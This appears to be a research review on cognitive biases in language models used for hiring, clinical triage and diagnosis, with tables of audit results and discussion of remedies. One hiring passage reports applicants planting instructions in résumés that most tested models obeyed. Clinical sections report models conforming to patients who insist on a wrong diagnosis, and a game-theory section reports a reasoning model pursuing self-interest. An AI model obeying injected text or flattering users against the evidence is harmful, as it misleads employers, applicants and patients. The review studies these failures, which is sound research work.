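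| Candidate | Inclusive posting | "Cultural fit" posting |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

White candidates had the lowest average rating under both wordings, so the "cultural fit" language mostly removed a lead that the other groups had under inclusive language. Kitahara and Yamaguchi instead describe the other groups' larger falls as a penalty on non-White candidates. But the models were rating how well a job suited the candidate, and a posting that welcomes applicants from under-represented backgrounds might reasonably suit those applicants better.

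Women scored 6.72 for postings with competitive, assertive language and 7.53 for postings with cooperative language, a significant difference. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11. Women therefore trailed men by 0.13 points for the competitive postings and led by 0.42 for the cooperative ones.

Audits that change only the name on a résumé can't detect bias that enters through the rest of it. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names from about 10,000 real applications and compared how often each racial group scored at or above a cutoff. With GPT-4o, 76.6% of Asian applicants and 59.3% of Native American and Alaska Native applicants reached the cutoff, an impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) of 0.77. US regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. Across nine general-purpose models, the lowest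 ratio by race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

These applicants had different résumés, so the gaps could reflect qualifications, bias or both. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model performed best in the comparison.

A model that scores a résumé the same under two different names may still score it differently with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless version. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified résumé higher with either a man's or a woman's name.

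### Which of these biases do recruiters share?

GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for White names matches the human pattern. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large US companies in which White names received 1.6 percentage points more callbacks, and a 2004 experiment with a gap of about 3.2 points. Gaps that are similar in points can still differ widely in proportion, depending on how many applicants are accepted. Employers in the 2004 experiment called back only about 6.5% of applicants with Black names, so the gap meant 50% more callbacks for White names. The same gap would be proportionally much smaller for a screener that accepts half of all applicants.

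The later models' preference for Black names runs opposite to those field experiments, so the usual correction for human bias would make it worse.

Models also differ from people in how they respond to job postings. In studies of people, assertive language in postings makes women feel they belong less and reduces their interest in applying. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models played female job seekers, they rated assertive and cooperative postings almost equally, at 8.35 and 8.47. The models showed the effect only when they played recruiters.

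Order effects are harder to classify because neither Roy and colleagues nor Vohra and Ravikiran gave recruiters the same task as the models. In an online shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, viewing a product first changed people's choices by only 4 points, but this result may not apply to recruiters.

A stereotype in a model's writing doesn't always appear in its scores. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to invent names for people in various jobs, fewer than 1% of the orthopaedic surgeons were women, while over 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists were. Yet three of the four models showed no significant gender differences when they scored résumés.

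An applicant can write an instruction to the model inside a résumé, such as to treat every requirement as met. Without protection against this, three of the four models tested often complied. This weakness has no real human equivalent, because a recruiter who noticed such an instruction would be more likely to reject the applicant.

### Emotional appeals and recruiters' moods

None of the main audits directly tests how emotion affects hiring decisions. Gao and colleagues, Vohra and Ravikiran, Roy and colleagues, Nghiem and colleagues, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied names, stated identities, qualifications, order or wording. They did not add a hardship story, an enthusiastic or warm cover letter, or a recruiter's bad mood. Nghiem and colleagues measured emotional tone only in the models' summaries.

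The closest result concerns employment gaps, which hardship often explains. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work. All ten leaned towards the view that candidates with an employment gap are equally capable. The researchers also reversed each statement, so a general tendency to disagree should cancel out. But the test measured stated opinions about candidates in general. A model could express this view and still mark down a particular résumé with a two-year gap, and the test doesn't show whether explaining the gap by a bereavement would help.

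Experiments on other tasks suggest that emotion could affect hiring decisions. Tak and colleagues found that anger made a small model recommend harsher punishments, and Saim and Jiang found that a few emotional words changed models' judgements of how acceptable an act was. If hiring works similarly, an angry recruiter's prompt might make the model stricter with every applicant, while a moving cover letter would help only its writer. The letter would then change who gets an interview, even if the total number of interviews stayed the same.

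A change in score would not always be an error, since enthusiasm may be relevant to a sales job and an illness may explain a gap in employment. Roy and colleagues' résumés can help show how large a change is. MiniMax-M3's score for the software engineer fell by 12.5 points when three required qualifications were removed, or about 4 points for each. If a paragraph about hardship raised the score by 4 points, it would make up for roughly one missing qualification. This test would need a neutral paragraph of the same length for comparison, because Coda-Forno and colleagues found that neutral passages raised measured bias about as much as anxious ones.

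## Do clinical judgements by models anchor on first impressions or shift with emotional tone?

Language models rely heavily on a patient's main complaint, and older models often abandon the right diagnosis when a patient keeps insisting on a wrong one. Emotional wording has a weaker and less consistent effect. It barely changes scores on medical exams, but it may change a model's advice on whether to see a doctor. Some of those changes may not be biases, because distress can be a symptom.

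### Triage one answer at a time

A triage nurse in an emergency department asks what is wrong, measures vital signs and takes a short history before deciding how urgently the patient needs care. Most tests of models supply only the finished record of this conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models the conversation in stages.

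Researchers used language models to turn 425 real emergency records into conversations of about 20 turns each. Six models then rated the patient's urgency from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (needs no tests, scans or similar resources). The models gave their first rating after four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and rated the patient again after each further quarter of the conversation.

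The researchers scored the ratings with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the level in the hospital record:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients rated level i by the model and level j in the record, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two ratings were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, it penalizes rating a level 1 patient as level 5 16 times as much as rating the same patient as level 2.

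| Model | Finished record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Change in the whole-conversation score without the first four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | −0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | −0.022 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | −0.010 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | −0.089 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | −0.040 |
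| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | −0.062 |

Reading the rest of the conversation didn't help. The two Qwen models got significantly worse, and the changes in the other four were within the margin of error. The models gave these ratings with reasoning mode off, but turning it on rarely improved them.

The conversations contained enough information for a good rating. Three clinicians with emergency experience read 50 of them, decided for themselves when they had seen enough, and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Models given the same choice scored between 0.01 and 0.30. Most of the models committed to a rating a quarter or half of the way through, while the clinicians tended to wait. The gap may be smaller in more natural conversations. On another 50 conversations, written by clinicians, the models' final scores were between 0.48 and 0.63, though the margin of error is wide with so few cases.

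### Is this anchoring?

Srirag and colleagues describe the problem as anchoring on the chief complaint, and their tests partly support this. Deleting the opening turns lowered the models' first scores by 0.03 to 0.21, while deleting later turns barely changed them. The models evidently got most of their useful information from the complaint.

But anchoring also depends on what comes first, so if the models were anchoring, shuffling the conversation should have damaged their final ratings. Shuffling did lower their first scores by 0.09 to 0.25, as expected, since they then started with random fragments. By the end, none of the six models' scores differed detectably from normal. All six also returned to their usual final scores when the complaint came at the very end. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma model, even deleting the complaint made no clear difference to the final score.

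These results suggest that the models use the chief complaint wherever it appears and make poor use of everything else. They don't rule out anchoring, because the order could have changed individual ratings in ways that cancelled out in the overall score.

As later evidence came in, the four open-weight models moved away from the correct urgency level. The probability they assigned to it fell between the first rating and the last, to between a half and a sixth of its starting value (as a geometric average). This differs from anchoring, in which a judge adjusts in the right direction but too little.

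All six models mostly chose urgency levels 2 and 3, so they underrated many patients who needed immediate treatment. Missed warning signs probably weren't the cause. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list red flags from the later turns, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 for each of the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 for each of the least urgent.

Some reliance on the complaint is correct, because the first two steps of the official triage procedure depend mainly on the complaint and the initial vital signs. Srirag and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors also anchor, so the clinicians' high scores on these conversations don't show that doctors are free of the bias.

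*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes similar signs in medical imaging, where models settled on a diagnosis early and kept favouring it after noticing findings that contradicted it. GPT-5 also tended to read rare abnormalities as common acute conditions such as pneumonia. The researchers identified these patterns by reading the models' reasoning, and they describe them as tendencies rather than established mechanisms.

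### Patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis

Patients may arrive with their own diagnosis and defend it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated such patients using 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the neutral version, it described the case fully and accurately. In the biased version, it adopted one of the wrong answers as its own diagnosis, emphasised the symptoms that fitted and played down the rest, but was instructed not to leave out any relevant facts.

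The model being tested couldn't see the original question and had to learn about the case from the patient. After three rounds of conversation, it chose one of four answers.

| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with an insistent patient | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
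| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |

With an insistent patient, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing. In 81% of its errors, it gave the patient's own diagnosis, so it ended up agreeing with a mistaken patient in about 61% of all its consultations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about 16%.

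Zuo and colleagues count a model as conforming if more than a third of its errors match the patient's belief, since each question has three wrong answers. That threshold is too low because they chose as the patient's belief the wrong answer that seemed most plausible as a patient's explanation, and a model might favour a plausible wrong answer without any pressure. This could partly explain why 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors matched the patient's belief, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81% is much harder to explain this way.

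The results for o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the table, suggest that some of the accuracy is lost during the interview. It lost only 2 points when it questioned the insistent patients itself. The researchers also had it diagnose patients from transcripts of the other models' interviews. Compared with doing the interview itself, this lowered its accuracy by 2 to 9 points for neutral patients and 10 to 21 points for insistent ones. The weaker interviewers may have asked less useful questions, or repeated the patient's theory until it looked like an established fact.

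These errors could occur because the model anchors on a diagnosis that appears early, or because chat training rewards agreeing with the patient. Having the patient mention the theory only once would help distinguish these explanations, since anchoring should persist without repetition. The simulation is also harsher than most consultations, because few real patients name a specific wrong disease at the start and defend it to the end.

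### One misleading sentence

An earlier benchmark, BiasMedQA, applied much less pressure. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) added a single misleading sentence to each of 1,273 exam questions. They used seven kinds of sentence, each promoting a wrong answer. In one, the patient was convinced of that answer, and in another, the model had recently seen a similar patient with that diagnosis. The most damaging kind told the model that it believed most of its colleagues favoured the wrong answer, and it reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 49.7% to 23.9%. GPT-4's accuracy fell 14 points from 72.7% with the same kind of sentence, but only about 5 points on average across all seven.

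Models now do much better on the original questions. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on a four-option version. Resistance to the misleading sentences has also improved, though less evenly. When *HALF* (2025) repeated the test, o4-mini scored 92.46% without the misleading sentences and an average of 1.9 points lower with them. GPT-4.1 scored 87.51% without them, but 9 points lower when the question included a sentence naming an incorrect diagnosis as the one doctors make most often in such cases. The same sentence lowered DeepSeek V3's score by 25 points, more than any of the seven sentences had lowered GPT-4's.

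Whether it is irrational for a model to change its diagnosis in response to a sentence in the prompt depends partly on what the sentence says. A true statement about what doctors usually diagnose in similar cases is evidence, and Bayes' rule requires the model to take it into account. The model should choose a different diagnosis only if the details of the case point more strongly to it. A statement about what the hospital "has been using" for ten years gives the model no such reason to change its answer when the question asks for a diagnosis.

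### Emphasis and doubt in the patient's words

Patients also differ in how they describe the same symptoms. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages in two tones. The "colorful" version added words such as "really" and "very", and the "uncertain" version added expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "maybe". They also made versions that swapped or removed the patient's gender. Five models then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

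Ten physicians answered the same questions. Three of them voted on each original message, and the majority answer counted as correct. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians 90.5%. This comparison favours the physicians, because each one's vote helped decide the majority. Even three physicians answering at random would agree with their own majority 75% of the time.

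GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points with colorful wording and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9, but tone may not explain all of either drop. The original messages came from four collections, and the researchers changed the tone in only two of them, a Reddit medical forum and a set of cancer cases. Messages from those two collections may be harder to judge. The physicians' average score was also about 7 points lower on the colorful messages than on the full set of originals.

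A second analysis compares each rewritten message with its original, including only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. It averages the tone and gender changes together.

| Judge | Accuracy on all originals | Change in accuracy on matched cases, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
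| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

This is better evidence that the models changed their advice when the physicians saw no reason to. It can't show that physicians are steadier in general, because the analysis leaves out every case where their majority opinion changed, which almost guarantees a small change for physicians.

It's also unclear how much of the effect is due to tone. The gender changes and the tone changes each lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about 15 points on average, so it may have reacted to any rewriting. A neutral paraphrase would have been a useful control. The tone rewrites were also mild and didn't have to sound panicked. In one example, a person whose arms sometimes hurt after sneezing now writes that they "really sometimes hurt", which tests emphasis more than fear.

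Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency. Greater caution would explain the extra visits, but it should also mean that fewer patients miss care they need. Qwen2.5-32B missed considerably more necessary care under some rewrites, and DeepSeek-R1 often made both kinds of error, so these two models seem to have become worse at distinguishing patients who need care from those who don't. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

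### Why exam scores barely move

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions preceded by a short sentence expressing one of six emotions, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here." On medical exam questions, accuracy stayed close to its usual level with every emotion.

Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference. Four graduate students also wrote sentences for a sample of the questions, and these gave much the same results as GPT-4o's sentences. The effects were larger and less consistent on a test of everyday social reasoning, where a feeling might matter to the answer.

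These results are consistent with the changes in triage advice because an exam question has a fixed right answer, which often scores well above the alternatives. If a model scores the correct diagnosis 8 and the next one 5, emotional wording that moves each score by up to half a point can't change the answer. But if the model recommends a clinic visit whenever urgency reaches 5, and many patients score between 4.5 and 5.5, the same half point could change the advice for most of them.

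Exam options also have no natural order from calm to alarmed, so fear gives a model no reason to prefer one disease over another, whereas in triage it suggests more care. A stable exam score doesn't mean that a model will resist other kinds of pressure. When Zuo and colleagues used questions from the same exam, accuracy fell sharply in the weaker models because insistent patients argued for a particular wrong answer.

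The two studies of tone also used different kinds of emotion. The emotional sentences in the exam mostly expressed how the user felt about the question or the model answering it, which is close to incidental emotion. Gourabathina and colleagues changed how patients described their own symptoms. Rewording may also matter more than emotion. Llama 3.3 scored 95.0% on school mathematics problems without an emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.1% with one in front. Its accuracy fell to between 87.2% and 93.3% when Zhao, Yang and colleagues paraphrased the problems.

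### Optimistic and pessimistic specialists

Emotional framing had a much larger effect when it was part of the role assigned to the model. In *Affective-ROPTester*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to use hospital admission notes to classify premature babies as low, medium or high risk for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The prompt cast the model as an eye specialist with a negative, neutral or positive outlook. Of the 331 babies in the test set, 112 were low risk. The researchers report that one model classified 76.79% of these low-risk babies (86) as high risk with the negative prompt, 50% (56) with the neutral one and 21.43% (24) with the positive one.

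Optimism appeared to make the models more accurate. Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 33.5% with the negative prompt to 37.8% with the neutral one and 50.5% with the positive one. The first two figures are very poor, since random guessing would give about 33%. The models already overestimated risk, and optimism countered that error. The effect was smaller in o4-mini, which was slightly less accurate with the positive prompt (53.5%) than with the neutral one (55.0%).

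The positive prompt set a mood, but it also described a specialist who believed that most cases could avoid the disease, which is a claim about how common the disease is. A model that used this claim as evidence would lower its estimates even if the emotional tone had no effect. A prompt describing a cheerful specialist with no view on the odds would have tested the effect of mood separately.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. An unnecessary eye examination is unpleasant for a baby and costs money, but missing a high-risk baby could lead to blindness. A hospital could reasonably prefer the less accurate prompt if the model identified more of the babies who needed treatment when using it.

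### When distress is evidence

Responding to emotion can be correct. Srirag and colleagues gave their models triage rules that put a patient with "severe pain or distress" at level 2, so a model that rates such a patient as more urgent is following the rules. Distress may also be the main problem, as when a patient is suicidal.

When a patient's distress matters only as a clue to something else, Bayes' rule determines how much weight it should get. Suppose that 10 in every 100 patients with a certain kind of chest pain have a dangerous condition. Six of those 10 sound panicked, and so do 36 of the other 90. A panicked patient then has a 6 in 42 chance of being in danger, or about 14%, compared with 10% when tone is ignored. That justifies a small increase in urgency. If panic were equally common in both groups, it would not justify any increase.

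By the same figures, 4 of the 58 calm patients are in danger, or about 7%, which is still far too high a risk to send them home. A model that depends on panic to recognise an emergency would miss these 4 of the 10 dangerous cases. In a crowded waiting room, moving frightened patients up the queue also makes everyone else wait longer.

A patient's doubt can also be clinical evidence. "I think I passed out" is a weaker report of fainting than "I passed out", and a clinician might need to ask what happened. Gourabathina and colleagues treat the physicians' unchanged answers as a sign that the rewording didn't matter, but concede that this doesn't make the two messages clinically equivalent. Physicians could also be wrong to disregard a patient's tone. Patient outcomes would be the most convincing benchmark, but they aren't available for messages that GPT-4o rewrote.

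Testing incidental emotion avoids these difficulties. A model is biased if it rates a patient as more urgent because a nurse complained about a long shift before entering the case.

### An anxiety score is not a decision

Clinical users may also expose a model to upsetting material, especially in mental health care. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer a standard 20-item anxiety questionnaire, with items such as "I am tense". Scores range from 20 to 80, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety in people. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without any story and 67.8 after first-person stories of traumatic events, each about 300 words long. The highest score, 77.2, followed a military story.

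The researchers then added relaxation exercises after the stories, and the average fell to 44.4. The most effective exercise, which ChatGPT had written for chatbots, lowered the average to 35.6. Neutral texts raised the score less than any trauma story and lowered it less than any exercise.

GPT-4 made no clinical decisions in this study, so the results don't show that its clinical judgement changed. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the questionnaire answers and leave the effect on medical decisions to later research. GPT-4 saw the frightened narrator's story again before every questionnaire item, so it could have rated "I am tense" highly by continuing in the narrator's voice.

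The case for calming the model depends on earlier evidence that anxious prompts increase bias. That evidence is weak, because Coda-Forno and colleagues found that neutral passages increased measured bias about as much. A direct test would give a model the same triage cases after a trauma story, after the story and a relaxation exercise, and after neutral text of the same length. If the anxiety questionnaire score fell from 68 to 44 but the triage levels stayed the same, the score would be of little use to a hospital.

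### Accurate and biased at once

A model can have these biases and still diagnose better than many doctors. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced results in the journal *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard published cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

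*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Microsoft's emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED. The triage study by Srirag and colleagues used the same database. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that performed best inside MAI-DxO, but in the triage conversations it scored 0.280 when it could choose when to commit to an answer, far below the clinicians.

Differences between the tasks could explain this. MAI-DxO can request information it lacks, and its agents challenge each other's theories, while GPT-5.5 had to answer from a fixed conversation without reasoning mode. Naming a disease is also a different skill from judging how long someone can safely wait. The human comparison groups differed too, since Microsoft tested generalists on hard cases that specialists would normally handle, while Srirag and colleagues tested clinicians with emergency experience on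 a routine emergency task.

An accuracy figure can also hide a bias completely. Suppose a patient's insistence on a wrong diagnosis changed 5 correct answers in every 100 to incorrect ones. A system that scored 80% would fall to 75%, still well ahead of the physicians' 47%, so patients would be better off with the biased system than with the physicians. But the bias would harm 5 patients in every 100, and a tester could have found it by running each case twice, with and without the insistence.

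Microsoft's comparison used simulated consultations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft's planned hospital study could be a harder test, since some patients will be frightened and some will already be sure they know what is wrong.

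## Do longer reasoning, better prompts or other remedies remove the biases?

No remedy that researchers have measured removes all of these biases, and some make a model's decisions worse. Reasoning mode mainly corrects errors that a calculation can expose. Prompt instructions have small, uneven effects. Changes to the workflow, such as having a second model make the decision, can help much more, but they cost more and leave some of the bias.

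### Reasoning mode and coherent choices

Tak and colleagues ran their coherence tests and economic tasks on models with and without reasoning. The reasoning models consistently passed more of the coherence tests across model families and sizes.

When choosing between a gamble and a sure sum, models without reasoning often gambled at about the same rate whether the gamble was worth 15% less than the sure sum or 15% more. With reasoning, they switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where the two were worth the same. In the coin-flip task, the formulas fitted to several models without reasoning implied that a larger possible loss made them more willing to bet. Tak and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand the task, because it is hard to imagine anyone having that preference. Reasoning did not correct the reversed buying and selling prices or the avoidance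 of unknown odds.

They also argue that reasoning makes models more sensitive to induced emotion because it lets them justify the emotion. In their clearest example, Qwen3-4B chose to save fewer lives because the prompt had told it to act afraid. But when they prompted the same model to be angry and asked the same question, it noted the anger, called the question straightforward and chose to save more lives. Reasoning can therefore help a model dismiss an emotion as well as justify one, and two transcripts aren't enough to tell which is more common.

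Lin and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of emotion vectors on decisions in 18 of 23 small models. In Qwen3-4B, the average shift rose from 15.8% to 23.9% of the range of possible answers. In Qwen3's reasoning mode, longer reasoning was also associated with more changed decisions and more emotional words. They suggest that a small early disturbance grows as the model builds on its own text.

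Step-by-step reasoning seems to make small models easier to disturb in general, not only through emotion. In the control condition, reasoning also increased the effect of random vectors in 19 of the 23 models. In Qwen3-4B, that effect rose from 16.2% to 24.5%, almost the same increase as with emotion vectors. Shifts in the direction expected of people increased in only nine models. Emotion introduced through a prompt may work differently, since the model can reason about whether to follow the instruction.

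### Calculation and cooperation

Reasoning can also make models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which four players each have 100 points and decide whether to keep them or put them in a shared pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player's 100-point contribution adds only 50 points to their own share, so keeping the points always leaves that player with more. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

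GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% after working through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced cooperation by more than half. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Each cell of the table shows the figure without reasoning, followed by the figure with it.

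| Models | Points given away in the dictator game (of 100) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the shared pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

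Three more games measured whether a model would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts. For example, o1 punished a player who had taken points from someone else in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek and Claude, reasoning increased punishment in two of the three games.

Most of these pairs are separate models, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison in the table because Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in one model, and its cooperation barely fell with reasoning on. The test with GPT-4o's reasoning steps also used a single model, but cooperation fell by a large amount. Reasoning does reduce cooperation in some models, but the size of the drop varies widely.

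Whether reasoning improves the models' choices depends on the standard. Keeping points is rational if only a player's own points matter, and the models would score better with reasoning on a benchmark that used this standard. But the prompt never told the models to maximise their own points. In one trial, GPT-4o added a goal of its own, ensuring self-interest, to its reasoning steps.

When the models played ten rounds together, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, which gradually shrank. A purchasing agent that reasoned like o1 might get a better price on each order but lose the firm a good supplier.

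### Clinical errors that survive reasoning

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British exam for doctors training in internal medicine. The model answered each question three times in each of two modes, and got 94.8% of answers right in the fast Instant mode and 97.2% in Thinking mode. Two reviewers then identified the main error in the explanation for each wrong answer, without knowing which mode had produced it.

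| Main error | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading or contradicting the question | 9 | 3 |
| Availability bias (favouring a familiar diagnosis) | 7 | 4 |
| Commission bias (adding an unnecessary diagnosis, test or treatment) | 4 | 2 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 2 |
| Omission bias (here, overlooking a key detail) | 3 | 0 |
| Premature closure (settling on an answer too early) | 3 | 0 |
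| Faulty chain of reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 1 |
| Satisficing (accepting the first adequate option) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 16 |

The number of errors that the reviewers classed as cognitive biases fell from 20 to 10. These counts are too small to show that reasoning eliminates any particular bias, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The questions didn't include a misleading hint or an insistent patient, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model resists pressure.

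Reasoning seems to have made the model repeat its errors less often, without greatly reducing the number of questions it got wrong at least once. This happened on 12 questions in Instant mode and 11 in Thinking mode. Out of three attempts at each of those questions, Instant mode was wrong an average of 2.5 times and Thinking mode about 1.5 times.

Reasoning also created some errors. On a question about how a drug causes an electrolyte disturbance, instant mode answered correctly two out of three times. Thinking mode was wrong twice, after identifying the correct mechanism and rejecting it as "too trivial".

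The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. Diyasena and colleagues cite a study of radiology guidelines in which GPT-5's accuracy was 88.5% in Instant mode and 96.5% in Thinking mode. In another study they cite, GPT-5.2's ratings of patients' physical condition before anaesthesia matched the specialists' ratings in 75% of cases in Instant mode but 68.8% in Thinking mode.

### Telling a model to be rational

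A simpler remedy is to ask the model for better judgement. Bini and colleagues began the prompt with a sentence telling twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, but most of the biased answers remained. Telling the models to act as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers to preference questions by 3.9 points.

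The rational-investor prompt also made models 11.4 points more likely to report using analytical thinking instead of intuition. Bini and colleagues take this as evidence of how the prompt works. But this evidence is self-reported, and a model playing a rational investor might call its thinking analytical regardless of how it reached its answer.

Adding more detailed instructions to the rational-investor prompt did not reduce bias on the three questions about framing, loss aversion and small probabilities. The researchers told the model to list the possible wealth outcomes, calculate the utility of each, weight it by its probability and add up the results. Their standard answer format asked for a choice before an explanation, so if they kept that format here, the model gave its choice before working through these steps.

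Another version summarised the errors that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people and told the model to avoid them. Rational answers fell by about 29 points, and human-like answers rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information made the answers less rational. A more specific possibility is that describing the human answers in detail made the model more likely to give them, despite the final instruction to avoid them.

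### Insistent patients and a second opinion

Zuo and colleagues tried three corrective prompts in simulated consultations with patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis. One told the model to look for bias in what the patient said, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered accuracy in two of the other five models. Another told the model to separate objective facts from subjective claims before deciding, and it made four of the six models worse. Patients often give their theory and their symptoms in the same sentence, so a model that tries to ignore the theory may also ignore evidence.

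The third prompt was an instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects. It improved every model's results by 2.5 to 5.5 points, perhaps because it didn't require the model to identify biased statements.

Zuo and colleagues got larger gains when one model interviewed the patient and o1-mini made the diagnosis from that interview. The last two columns of the table show how much accuracy fell for each arrangement when the patient was insistent rather than neutral.

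| Interviewing model | Accuracy with an insistent patient | With the "all aspects" prompt | With o1-mini diagnosing | Points lost to insistence | Points lost with o1-mini diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 39.8% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 78.6% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
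| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 29.6% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |

Zuo and colleagues calculate that the second model recovered about 90% to 139% of the lost accuracy for every interviewer except GPT-4o. These figures overstate the protection against bias, because o1-mini was also better at diagnosing neutral patients. The last two columns separate the two effects. The loss caused by the patient's insistence fell by roughly 40–60% for the four weakest interviewers, but grew with GPT-4o as interviewer.

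A clinic would pay for a second model to read every consultation and would still lose 5 to 15 points when patients are insistent. The second model also can't ask questions that the interviewer missed.

### Rewording the question

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) addresses framing effects in judgements about social groups. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype, but a model may reject one and accept the other. In a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions, Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men when the question was framed positively, and men over non-binary people when it was framed negatively. If men had a 50% chance of a favourable decision, the measured gaps would give non-binary people a chance of about 55% with the positive framing and 44% with the negative one.

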